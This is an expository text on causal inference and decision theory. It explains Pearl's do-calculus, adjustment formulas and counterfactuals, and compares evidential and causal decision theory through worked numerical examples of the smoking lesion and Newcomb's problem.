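Suppose it rains with probability 0.2, a sprinkler runs with probability 0.5 whatever the weather, and the pavement is wet exactly when it rains, the sprinkler runs, or both. The pavement is then wet with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Finding it wet raises the probability of rain to P(rain | wet) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. If you wet it yourself with a bucket of water, you learn nothing about the weather, so P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.2.

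| Weather and sprinkler | Beforehand | After seeing a wet pavement | After wetting the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, sprinkler on | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Rain, sprinkler off | 0.1 | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| No rain, sprinkler on | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| No rain, sprinkler off | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Seeing that the pavement is wet rules out the last row, where there is no rain and no sprinkler, and the probabilities of the other three rows rise in proportion. Wetting the pavement with a bucket leaves all four rows possible, because the bucket makes the pavement wet even in the last row without changing the weather or the sprinkler. Huber identifies this second calculation with what Lewis called imaging, in which the probability of each possibility moves to the closest possibility where some condition holds.

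### Three ways to write an intervention

One way starts from the product formula. For the pavement, it reads:

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

To compute do(wet), we delete the last factor and assign probability zero to every state in which the pavement is dry. The remaining product, P(rain) × P(sprinkler), gives the right-hand column of the table. In general, if X = x in a complete state, the probability of that state under do(X = x) is the product of the usual factors for every variable except X. Otherwise, its probability is zero. This rule is the truncated factorisation, which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines called the manipulation theorem.

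Conditioning on X = x keeps the factor for X and divides everything by P(x). The factor gives extra weight to causes that make x likely, so observing x is evidence about its causes. An intervention drops the factor, so setting X to x provides no evidence about the causes of X.

A second way to compute an intervention is to change the structural equations. The equation "wet = true" replaces "wet = rain or sprinkler", and the other equations stay the same. Pearl traces the idea of "wiping out" an equation to Strotz and Wold in 1960. In the graph, this change deletes the arrows into the variable that somebody sets, so it is known as graph surgery. The arrows out of the variable stay, since a wet pavement is slippery even if somebody wetted it with a bucket.

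Replacing an equation also works when error terms are correlated and the product formula fails. In the sealed-envelope example, suppose the confederate in Mongolia decides to announce 10 whatever she rolls. Her announcement no longer depends on the number in the envelope, so the probability of a 4 on Neptune stays at 1/12, whereas a genuine 10 would rule out a 4 there.

The third way leaves the existing arrows in place and gives the pavement another parent, F, which has no parents of its own. F can be "idle", "set to wet" or "set to dry". When F is idle, the pavement depends on the rain and the sprinkler as before. Otherwise, the pavement takes the value that F specifies.

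Suppose a neighbour empties a bucket over the pavement on 10% of days, whatever the weather. The pavement is then wet with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and finding it wet raises the probability of rain to 0.2 / 0.64, or about 31%. That probability falls back to 20% if you then learn that the neighbour used his bucket, and rises to about 33% if you learn that he did not. Both figures come from ordinary conditioning. P(rain | do(wet)) is the probability of rain given that somebody made the pavement wet, which is different evidence from the pavement being wet.

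### Intervening as conditioning

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, reaches a similar result without adding a variable. An agent who intervenes learns more than that X = x. She learns that somebody has made it so while everything outside the model stayed the same. Huber therefore conditions on X = x together with each possible setting u of the exogenous variables, which are the variables that have no causes in the model, and averages the results using the original probabilities:

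P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) × P(u)

The formula requires the agent to know which variables are exogenous, but not how the arrows run among the others. In the pavement example, the formula conditions on a wet pavement with no rain and no sprinkler. That combination has probability zero before anyone intervenes, so any probability conditional on it is undefined. Huber acknowledges that such gaps can arise and assumes that some precaution deals with them. His companion paper provides one by giving a positive probability to every combination of values, including those that the equations rule out. In the example, this means allowing in advance for the possibility that somebody wets the pavement with a bucket of water.

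Treating an intervention as evidence gives the right answer only if the intervention is independent of the background variables. If the neighbour uses his bucket mainly on dry days, learning that he used it is evidence of dry weather, and P(rain | F = set to wet) falls below 0.2. Huber concludes that Meek and Glymour's version of causal decision theory is a kind of evidential decision theory. His conclusion depends on the independence assumption, and some philosophers doubt that an agent's own choice always satisfies it.

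The statistician Philip Dawid writes interventions with a similar extra variable but assigns it no probability. Richardson and Robins explain in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023) that this variable, the regime indicator, is a label that picks out one of several probability distributions. One distribution describes the system left alone, and each of the others describes it under a possible intervention. A causal assumption is then a claim that some part of the distribution is the same in different regimes, for example that rain has probability 0.2 whether or not anybody wets the pavement. This approach suits agents who are unwilling to assign probabilities to their own acts.

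Dawid's newer version also includes a variable for the value X would have taken without the intervention. Richardson and Robins represent the same information by splitting X in two in a "single-world intervention graph". One half has this natural value and keeps the arrows into X, and the other has the imposed value and keeps the arrows out of X. If you notice that the pavement is already wet and then empty a bucket over it, the probability of rain is 1/3, because the natural value is evidence of rain. P(rain | do(wet)) is 0.2 because it doesn't condition on that observation.

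### Modularity

All these methods assume modularity, which means that an intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls equations autonomous if each stays the same when others change, and stresses that probabilities alone cannot establish a causal assumption of this kind.

Suppose you wet the pavement with a hose, and running the hose stops the sprinkler because they share a water supply. Graph surgery on "wet" gives the sprinkler a 0.5 probability of running, but the true probability is zero. A better model gives the hose its own variable, with arrows to the pavement and the sprinkler, and treats turning on the hose as the intervention. Whether modularity holds therefore depends on how you set the variable, which do(wet) does not specify.

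Often an agent cannot set the variable of interest directly. A doctor cannot choose a patient's cholesterol level, for example, but can change the patient's diet. Pearl shows that an experiment on diet can reveal the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and there is no confounding between cholesterol and heart disease. The second condition is unnecessary if researchers can measure a variable that lies between cholesterol and heart disease.

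### The rules of the do-calculus

An agent who knows the graph and all its probabilities can compute the effects of any intervention by graph surgery. More often, some variables are unmeasured, so she does not know every factor in the product.

Pearl's 1995 paper opens with farmers who fumigate their fields to control eelworms, which damage oats. Their choice of which plots to treat depends on last year's eelworm population. Nobody measured that population or counted the birds that eat eelworms. Pearl shows that the effect of fumigation on the oat harvest can still be estimated from eelworm counts taken before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. This would not work if a hidden factor influenced both the harvest and the end-of-season count.

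An effect is identifiable if all models with the same graph and the same probabilities for the measured variables give the same value for it. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and match 99% of the time. In one model, Y copies X with a 1% error rate. In another, a hidden coin toss determines both X and Y, with a 1% error rate for Y. The first model gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.99 and the second gives 0.5. Both models fit a graph in which X has an arrow to Y and the two share a hidden cause, so no amount of data on X and Y can identify the effect in that graph.

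The do-calculus is a set of three rules for turning expressions that contain the do operator into expressions without it. Pearl (2012) states them compactly in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. In the conditions below, G is the causal graph, X̄ means the arrows into X are deleted, Z̲ means the arrows out of Z are deleted, and ⊥ means "is d-separated from". X, Y, Z and W can each be a set of variables.

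Rule 1 allows an agent to ignore an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G with X̄

This is the ordinary d-separation test, applied to the graph after surgery on X.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G with X̄ and Z̲

Without the arrows out of Z, the only routes from Z to Y are back-door paths, which start with an arrow into Z. If X and W block all of these paths, the only connection left between Z and Y is Z's influence on Y. Observing Z = z then supports the same forecast of Y as setting Z to z.

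Rule 3 allows an agent to ignore an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if (Y ⊥ Z | X, W) in G with X̄ and Z̄(W)

Here Z(W) consists of the variables in Z that are not ancestors of any variable in W after the arrows into X are deleted, and Z̄(W) means that the arrows into those variables are deleted too. If W is empty, all arrows into Z are deleted, and by the rule, setting Z makes no difference to variables that Z does not influence.

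In the pavement example, deleting the arrows into "wet" disconnects it from rain, so rule 3 gives P(rain | do(wet)) = P(rain) = 0.2. Rule 2 does not apply, because the arrow from rain to the pavement is an open back-door path.

Without the restriction to Z(W), rule 3 would wrongly equate P(rain | slippery) with P(rain | do(wet), slippery). Suppose again that 80% of wet pavements and 10% of dry ones are slippery. A slippery pavement is evidence of wetness and hence of rain, so P(rain | slippery) is 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31. But if you wet the pavement yourself, its being slippery is not evidence about the weather, so P(rain | do(wet), slippery) is 0.2. Since "wet" is an ancestor of "slippery", the restriction leaves the arrows into "wet" in place. "Rain" and "wet" are therefore not separated, and the rule does not apply.

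Pearl proves rules 2 and 3 by adding a variable like F. If X and W block all the back-door paths from Z to Y, the only open paths from F to Y run through Z, so once you know the value of Z it makes no difference whether F was idle. Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, show that rule 1 follows from the other two. Whenever rule 1's condition holds, you can turn the observation into an action by rule 2 and then drop the action by rule 3.

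Writers on decision theory often use "do-calculus" for the graph surgery itself. The usage also occurs in economics, where *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes performing surgery on the graph "using the do-calculus". An agent in Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion knows all the relevant probabilities, so she only needs the surgery. She would need the rules of the do-calculus if she had to work out the effects of her acts from incomplete data.

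### Adjusting for common causes

The most common way to estimate an effect without an experiment is to compare people who are alike in other relevant respects. Rules 2 and 3 show when this works. By the ordinary laws of probability,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x))

If Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y, rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). If no variable in Z is a descendant of X, setting X does not affect Z, and rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). The result is the back-door formula:

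P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

In the drug trial from the first section, suppose that sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Half the patients are men. The recovery rate under do(drug) is 0.5 × 18/30 + 0.5 × 2/10 = 40%, and under do(no drug) it is 0.5 × 7/10 + 0.5 × 9/30 = 50%. The raw rates are 50% with the drug and 40% without it, so adjusting for sex reverses them.

In the blood-pressure version of the example, the grouping variable is a descendant of the drug, so adjusting for it would violate the second condition. That graph has no back-door paths, so no adjustment is needed.

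The parents of X always satisfy both conditions, provided they have been measured. Other choices need more care. If Z is a common effect of two hidden variables, one influencing X and the other Y, adjusting for Z opens a path that was blocked. Pearl therefore warns against the common practice of adjusting for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible.

The formula gives the right answer only if the graph includes all the relevant common causes. In a comment on Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth said that epidemiologists wisely doubt this kind of assumption. Pearl had conceded that observational data usually cannot test the causal assumptions in a graph. Researchers can use the back-door criterion to clarify what they disagree about, but not to determine whether a hidden cause exists.

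### The front door

Sometimes an effect is identifiable even though X and Y have a hidden common cause. Pearl's example is a gene that might make people crave nicotine and also give them lung cancer. Nobody has measured the gene, so we can't adjust for it. But suppose that smoking can cause cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only through smoking.

The effect of smoking on tar has no confounding, because the only back-door path runs through cancer, which is a collider. Rule 2 therefore gives P(tar | do(smoking)) = P(tar | smoking). The effect of tar on cancer does have a back-door path, through smoking and the gene, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Combining the two steps gives the front-door formula, where Z lies between X and Y:

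P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

To see how much the formula can change a conclusion, take some invented figures. Half the population smokes, and tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The cancer rates are:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60% | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 30% | 20% |

Overall, 59% of smokers and 21% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 38 points. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 45% if everyone had tar and 35% if nobody did. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, so the cancer rate would be 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 35% = 44%. If nobody smoked, the rate would be 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 35% = 36%. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 8 points, and the other 30 points of the gap come from the hidden cause.

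The front-door formula does not require measuring the gene, but it makes demanding assumptions. It gives the wrong answer if smoking also harms the lungs by a route that does not involve tar, which is medically plausible. The smoking lesion problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that smoking has no effect on cancer.

### Whether three rules are enough

When Pearl published the rules, he had proved that they never give a wrong answer, but he did not know whether they could derive every identifiable effect. In 2006, two pairs of researchers independently proved that the rules can. So if repeated use of the rules cannot remove the do-operator from an expression, no other method can identify the effect from the same graph and data.

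Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm they had already shown to be complete, meaning it finds a formula for every identifiable effect and reports failure for the rest. The algorithm depends on two lemmas about breaking a large graph into smaller parts. Huang and Valtorta derived both lemmas from rules 2 and 3 and the ordinary laws of probability, so every formula the algorithm finds also follows from the rules.

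Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* proves the result and gives a graphical condition that holds exactly when an effect is identifiable. Their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* extends the completeness proof to effects conditional on an observation, such as P(y | do(x), z).

These theorems assume nothing about the form of the equations. With stronger assumptions, researchers can identify more effects. For example, if Y = bX + U, where U is a hidden error term correlated with X, researchers cannot calculate b from data on X and Y alone, but they can if they also have data on a third variable that influences X and is uncorrelated with U. The theorems assume unlimited data, so an identifiable effect may still be hard to estimate from a small sample.

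*Causality* (2018), a decision-theoretic paper that shares its main title with Pearl's book, derives a decision maker's beliefs about interventions from axioms about her preferences. It then proves that Pearl's way of computing interventions is the only model of causal effects for which rules 2 and 3 are complete. This result gives a reason to use the do-operator that doesn't depend on finding graph surgery intuitive, but it will persuade only those who accept the axioms.

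### Interventions that follow a policy

The expression do(X = x) describes a fixed intervention, which sets X to the value x in every case. A conditional intervention makes X depend on something the agent observes, and a stochastic one chooses X at random with specified probabilities, as when a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

In the pavement example, the probability that the pavement is wet is 1 if the gardener always runs the sprinkler and 0.2 if she never does. If she runs it with probability 0.75 regardless of the weather, the probability of wet pavement is the weighted average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. Huber shows that this averaging corresponds to Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence.

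Suppose instead that she switches the sprinkler on only when it is not raining. The pavement is then always wet, and she uses 20% less water than if she ran the sprinkler every day. If she forgets to switch it on for one dry day in ten, the pavement is wet with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. In general, if an agent observes Z before choosing X and sets X to x with probability P*(x | z), the probability of an outcome y under her policy is

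Σ_z Σ_x P(y | do(x), z) × P*(x | z) × P(z)

In the graph, the gardener's policy deletes any old arrows into the sprinkler and adds an arrow from rain. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can then infer that it is not raining. So an act can be correlated with something it does not affect even when the agent has complete control over the act.

### Counterfactuals and the three levels of question

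Suppose you find the pavement wet and want to know whether it would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off. This question is about the same pavement in two situations, the actual one and one in which the sprinkler is off. P(wet | do(sprinkler off)) is 0.2, but this does not take into account that you found the pavement wet. Adding "wet" to the right of the bar does not help, because it would then refer to the pavement after the intervention, and the answer would trivially be 1.

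Pearl answers such questions in three steps:

1. Update the probabilities of the error terms using the evidence. Here, the wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 1/3.
2. Carry out the intervention by replacing the equation for the sprinkler with "sprinkler = off".
3. Use the changed equations and the updated probabilities to predict the result. With the sprinkler off, the pavement is wet exactly when it rains, so the answer is 1/3.

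The error terms carry the evidence from the actual situation to the imagined one, so computing a counterfactual generally requires structural equations, even when the result of every experiment is known.

For example, two different models can explain a randomised trial in which half the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups. In the first model, half the patients have a condition that kills them with or without the drug. In the second, half have a condition that makes them die only if they take the drug, and the other half die only if they don't take it. Both models have the same graph and predict the same death rates for every possible trial. But if a patient took the drug and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died without it, while the second implies that the patient would have lived.

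Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

| Level | Question about the pavement | Answer | What is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | I see that it is wet. How likely is rain? | 1/3 | Probabilities |
| Intervention | I make it wet. How likely is rain? | 0.2 | Probabilities and a causal graph |
| Counterfactual | It is wet. How likely is it that it would have been wet with the sprinkler off? | 1/3 | Structural equations and the probabilities of the error terms |

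Richardson and Robins object to some uses of the third level. They argue that the assumption of independent error terms, which users of Pearl's equations usually make, is untestable and stronger than most purposes require. The assumption also lets researchers identify quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants to assign blame for a death, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to take the drug, because both models of the trial give her the same chance of dying under each option.

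### Lewis's similar worlds

Lewis analysed counterfactuals using possible worlds instead of structural equations. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in those most similar to ours. Such a world can have the same past as ours until a "small miracle", a slight breach of the laws of nature, makes A happen. In Pearl's account, replacing an equation corresponds to the miracle, and holding the error terms fixed keeps the background the same.

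Lewis wanted to define causation using counterfactuals, so he needed a standard of similarity between possible worlds that did not already assume causal facts. Pearl instead starts with causal equations and calculates the counterfactuals from them. This gives definite answers, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the equations.

Lewis's conditionals also allow a wider range of "if" clauses than the standard structural account, in which the clause must give particular values to particular variables. The clause "if it had rained or the sprinkler had run" does not determine which equations to replace. This affects decision theory because an agent may want to know the value of doing one thing or another before choosing between them. Huber reports that Pearl tried to extend the method to such cases in 2017 and concluded that they require more structure than a causal model contains.

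In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to keep Lewis's approach while making similarity precise. They describe each possible state by a set of facts and a set of causal rules. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule the other keeps and differs from the actual facts only where the other does. A small miracle is then a minimal change to the rules. They prove that a leading definition of "actual cause", which Joseph Halpern stated in terms of interventions, has an equivalent in their language that does not mention them.

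Their example is a video game in which pressing a certain key makes a character jump. Nobody has pressed the key, and the character is standing still. In the usual structural model, the character would jump if somebody pressed the key. On their account, it only might jump. One of the closest states keeps the rule linking the key to the jump, so the key is pressed and the character jumps. Another drops the rule and changes only the key, so the character stays still. Neither is closer, because the first keeps more of the rules and the second keeps more of the facts. To conclude that the character would jump, one has to add the assumption that the rule stays in force.

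To calculate expected utilities, an agent needs a probability for each outcome, and knowing only that "it might jump" does not give her one. She can get one by assuming that her act doesn't change the other causal rules, but this assumption is modularity, which Pearl includes in his definition of an intervention.

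## Expected utility computed from a causal graph

Given a causal graph and a way to compute interventions, evidential and causal decision theory can each be written as a one-line formula. The two formulas sum over the same outcomes with the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities.

### The two formulas

For an act a with possible outcomes y:

- EDT: EU(a) = Σ_y P(y | a) × U(y)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ_y P(y | do(a)) × U(y)

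An outcome here includes everything the agent cares about, including any pleasure or drawback of the act itself. If she observes something before choosing, the observation goes to the right of the bar in both formulas.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write both rules this way and compare what an agent must know to use them. She can apply EDT by watching similar agents face the same choice and recording what they did and how they fared. CDT requires her to know what would happen if similar agents were randomly assigned to acts. In Newcomb's problem, such an experiment measures the effect of the act only if the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. If the predictor could foresee them, it would fill the box for the agents assigned to take one box, and one-boxing would appear to cause the million.

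P(y | a) and P(y | do(a)) are equal, by rule 2 of the do-calculus, if no back-door path between the act and the outcome is open. For the student from the first section, studying has an expected utility of 7 and not studying has 5 under both formulas, if nothing influences both her studying and her passing. If conscientious students study more and would also be more likely than others to pass without studying, EDT overstates the benefit of studying, though studying may still have the higher expected utility under both formulas.

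If a back-door path between the act and the outcome is open, the act is evidence about the outcome beyond any effect the act has. EDT includes this evidence in expected utility, and CDT leaves it out.

### The smoking lesion in numbers

In the smoking lesion problem, the gene has arrows to smoking and cancer, and smoking has no arrow to cancer. Suppose half the population carries the gene. Among carriers, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Among non-carriers, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. The agent assigns a utility of 10 to smoking and −100 to cancer.

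Half the population smokes, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A smoker therefore carries the gene with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and gets cancer with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A nonsmoker carries the gene with probability 0.2 and gets cancer with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

To compute the probability of cancer under do(smoke), we delete the arrow from the gene to smoking. The probability of the gene stays at 0.5, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. It is also 0.3 under do(abstain).

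| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer, conditional on the act | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Expected utility under EDT | 10 − 42 = −32 | −18 |
| Probability of cancer if the agent sets the act | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected utility under CDT | 10 − 30 = −20 | −30 |

The expected utility of smoking is 14 units below that of abstaining under EDT and 10 units above it under CDT. The difference of 24 units is the disutility of cancer multiplied by the gap between 0.42 and 0.18, and it all comes from the path smoking ← gene → cancer.

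Learning whether she carries the gene would block that path. A carrier then expects −40 from smoking and −50 from abstaining, and a non-carrier expects 0 and −10, so she should smoke under both rules, whatever the result. An agent who follows EDT abstains if she doesn't know whether she carries the gene, even though she knows she would smoke after either test result. Some evidential theorists reply with the tickle defence, which holds that she would already know from her cravings whether she carries the gene.

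A theorem in Pearl's slides on Simpson's paradox shows that CDT cannot produce this kind of reversal. If an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup and does not change the subgroups' sizes, it also makes the event more likely overall. This is because the overall probability is an average over the subgroups, weighted by size, so both options use the same weights. Carriers make up half the population under both do(smoke) and do(abstain), so an option that is better for both carriers and non-carriers is better on average.

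This is the dominance principle, with "makes no difference to the state" meaning "has no effect on the state". An evidential theorist can accept the theorem but reject the advice, because she thinks the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2 for a smoker, and 0.2 and 0.8 for an abstainer.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

The act and the prediction in Newcomb's problem are correlated, but neither causes the other. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an arrow from the act to the prediction would not be causal, and nor would an arrow the other way, since altering the forecast would not alter the choice. They therefore add a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two:

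- disposition → act
- disposition → prediction
- act → money
- prediction → money

Suppose that each disposition has a probability of 0.5, that agents always act on their disposition, and that the prediction matches the disposition 99% of the time. An agent who takes one box must have the one-boxing disposition, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If she takes both, it is full with probability 0.01. EDT gives:

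- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Under do(act), the arrow from disposition to act disappears. The box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, whichever act she chooses. CDT gives:

- one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000
- two boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The figure of $500,000 depends on how common the two dispositions are. If 90% of people had the one-boxing disposition, CDT would give $892,000 for one-boxing and $893,000 for two-boxing, which is still a difference of $1,000.

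An agent who wants to get the causal answer from records of past games cannot adjust for disposition, because nobody with a one-boxing disposition ever takes two boxes. She can adjust for the prediction instead, because it also lies on the back-door path act ← disposition → prediction → money, and because the predictor is occasionally wrong, so the records include all four combinations of act and prediction.

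If the agent can see the prediction's result, the path is already blocked. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the money. An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so EDT and CDT each recommend taking both.

### The choice of graph and of node

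EDT's figures depend only on how often acts and outcomes occur together, so the direction of the arrows makes no difference to them. CDT's figures can change when the arrows do. Three causal stories fit the same 99% match between act and prediction:

| Causal story | CDT: one box | CDT: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition causes both the act and the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The predictor watches the act, then fills the box with a 1% error rate | $990,000 | $11,000 |
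| The predictor makes a forecast, then manipulates the agent into fulfilling it 99% of the time | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A modeller could draw an arrow from act to prediction for the standard problem, and the resulting Bayesian network would reproduce all the probabilities. But that arrow does not stand for a causal influence, so surgery on the network would give the figures for a different problem, in which the predictor watches the act. The recommendation would be wrong by CDT's own standard, even though the calculation was correct.

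An agent is often unsure which graph is right. Suppose the smoker knows only that 42% of smokers and 18% of abstainers get cancer. If a gene explains the whole difference, CDT gives smoking an expected utility of −20 and abstaining −30. If smoking causes the whole difference, CDT gives smoking −32 and abstaining −18. With a credence of r in the causal explanation, the expected utility is −20 − 12r for smoking and −30 + 12r for abstaining, so she should smoke only if r is below 5/12. The smoker in Stalnaker's letter thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so she should abstain, with an expected utility of −24 rather than −26.

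People who agree on the causal graph must still choose which variable the agent sets. *Decision theory*, an essay on what people calculate when they imagine acting differently, describes three ways to use Pearl's networks, in which the agent imagines setting her physical act, her internal state, or the output of the algorithm she runs. In causal decision theory she sets the act, while in timeless decision theory and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), she sets the output.

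In the disposition graph, setting the disposition to one-boxing keeps the arrows leading out of it. The agent then takes one box and finds it full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the disposition to two-boxing gives $11,000. EDT gets the same figures by conditioning on the act, whereas here they come from graph surgery. A causal theorist would agree that someone who could choose her disposition before the predictor examined her should use these figures. Whether they are relevant to someone already standing in front of the boxes is the old dispute over one-boxing, which the definition of the do-operator doesn't resolve.

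### Conditioning on an event or on an action

Meek and Glymour propose that evidential and causal decision theorists both maximise conditional expected utility but condition on different events. In the smoking lesion problem, the evidential theorist conditions on smoking, and the causal theorist conditions on an action that brings smoking about.

Schwarz explains the idea with a trial in which researchers pay people to take a product that health-conscious people tend to take anyway. Taking the product is normally evidence that someone cares about their health, but not in the trial, where participants take it for the money. The payment is one of the factors covered by the error term, and it is independent of how much anyone cares about health. On Schwarz's reading, Meek and Glymour recast the normative disagreement between the two camps as a disagreement about whether the agent's choice resembles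 the payment.

A causal theorist can represent the action as an extra variable, like F in the pavement example, with an arrow to smoking and no connection to the gene. Conditioning on "smoke" leaves the probability of the gene at 0.5 and gives an expected utility of −20, while conditioning on "abstain" gives −30, the same figures as CDT.

The extra variable can also represent an agent who is unsure whether she is intervening. Let q be her credence that she is. Suppose interventions are equally likely to make her smoke or abstain, and are independent of the gene. If she conditions on smoking alone, her probability of cancer is 0.3q + 0.42(1 − q), so the expected utility of smoking is −32 + 12q. The expected utility of abstaining is −18 − 12q. She therefore smokes if q is above 7/12, about 58%.

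In Newcomb's problem, a much smaller doubt is enough to change her decision. Under the same assumptions, one box is worth $990,000 × (1 − q) + $500,000 × q and two boxes are worth $11,000 × (1 − q) + $501,000 × q. She takes two boxes only if q is above 979/980, or about 99.9%, so she takes one box if she thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that her choice has its usual causes.

This conflicts with what causal theorists usually recommend. Lewis would tell her to take both boxes even if she were certain that her disposition had produced her choice, because the choice still has no effect on the money. Meek and Glymour's formula therefore matches CDT only for agents who are sure, or almost sure, that they are intervening.

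### Pearl on acts and actions

Pearl thinks an agent should always reason as if she were intervening. In section 4.1 of *Causality*, he distinguishes an act from an action. An observer sees an act from outside. It has causes in the agent's beliefs, character and circumstances, so the observer can predict it and learn from it. An action is an option the agent considers while she is deliberating. It has no causes in her model, so it is not evidence of anything. It becomes an act once she carries it out.

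An economist who sees a central bank raise interest rates may infer that the bank has worrying data on inflation. The bank's governors cannot learn about inflation by noticing that they are about to raise rates, and it would be absurd for them to keep rates low to avoid the bad news. Pearl blames the confusion of acts with actions for Newcomb's paradox and for evidential decision theory in general.

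Pearl's slides show the distinction with two copies of the same graph. The treatment keeps the arrow from its causes in the copy labelled "compelled act" and loses it in the copy labelled "free act". He adds a four-line rhyme from the book, with the advice never to use the evidence an act gives about its motives when deciding whether to perform it. He also describes free will as an illusion, and asks how a mind produces it, what use it has and whether it does any harm. So Pearl claims only that a deliberating agent should leave the causes of her choice out of her calculation, not that real choices have no causes.

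Decision analysts can also separate seeing from doing by treating "the barometer reads low" and "I pushed the needle to low" as two different events, each with its own conditional probabilities. Pearl accepts that this works, but it requires the modeller to list every possible action in advance. With ten yes-or-no variables, where an agent can set any of them and leave the others alone, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible interventions, each with its own probability distribution. A causal graph yields all these distributions from one set of probability tables. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, Pearl (2013) says the main purpose of causal models is to evaluate actions and policies that nobody had thought of when building the model.

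This is a strong argument for using causal graphs, even for evidential theorists, who also need to forecast the results of new actions. It gives less support to Pearl's rule about motives. In his 2021 note, Pearl writes that research on causal inference has settled the debate over P_x(y), the probability of y if the agent does x, by defining it through structural models. His examples are barometers, doctors' appointments and a drug trial, and almost nobody disputes the right answers. But in Newcomb's problem, an evidential theorist can accept every structural equation and every value of P(y | do(x)) and still deny that those are the probabilities to use when choosing. Pearl's definition does not prove the claim in the rhyme, which is what she denies.

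### Influence diagrams

Decision analysts drew graphs of choices before Pearl introduced the do-operator. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the influence diagram in 1981. Its nodes are usually drawn as circles for uncertain variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a circle means that its probabilities depend on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows that variable's value when she decides.

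Only the circles have probability tables. The squares don't need them, because the analyst does not have to specify how likely the agent is to choose each option. To solve the diagram, the analyst uses the circles' tables to calculate the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest.

An influence diagram of the smoking lesion has no arrow from the gene to smoking, because such an arrow would mean that the agent knows whether she is a carrier. The gene has probability 0.5 under both options, so the expected utility is −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining. This matches CDT's answer without any surgery, because the diagram has no arrow into smoking to delete.

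However, the standard diagram does not always give the same answer as CDT, because an arrow between a decision and an uncertain variable represents probabilistic dependence, which need not be causal. In Newcomb's problem, an analyst who thinks the prediction depends on the decision may draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction, and the expected utility computed from the diagram is then higher for taking one box.

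Heckerman and Shachter (1994) remove this ambiguity by defining cause and effect in terms of decisions. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if it would have the same value whichever option the agent chose. This is stricter than probabilistic independence. If you bet on a fair coin, your chance of winning is 50% whether you choose heads or tails. Winning is therefore independent of your choice but still responsive to it, because if you won with heads, you would have lost with tails.

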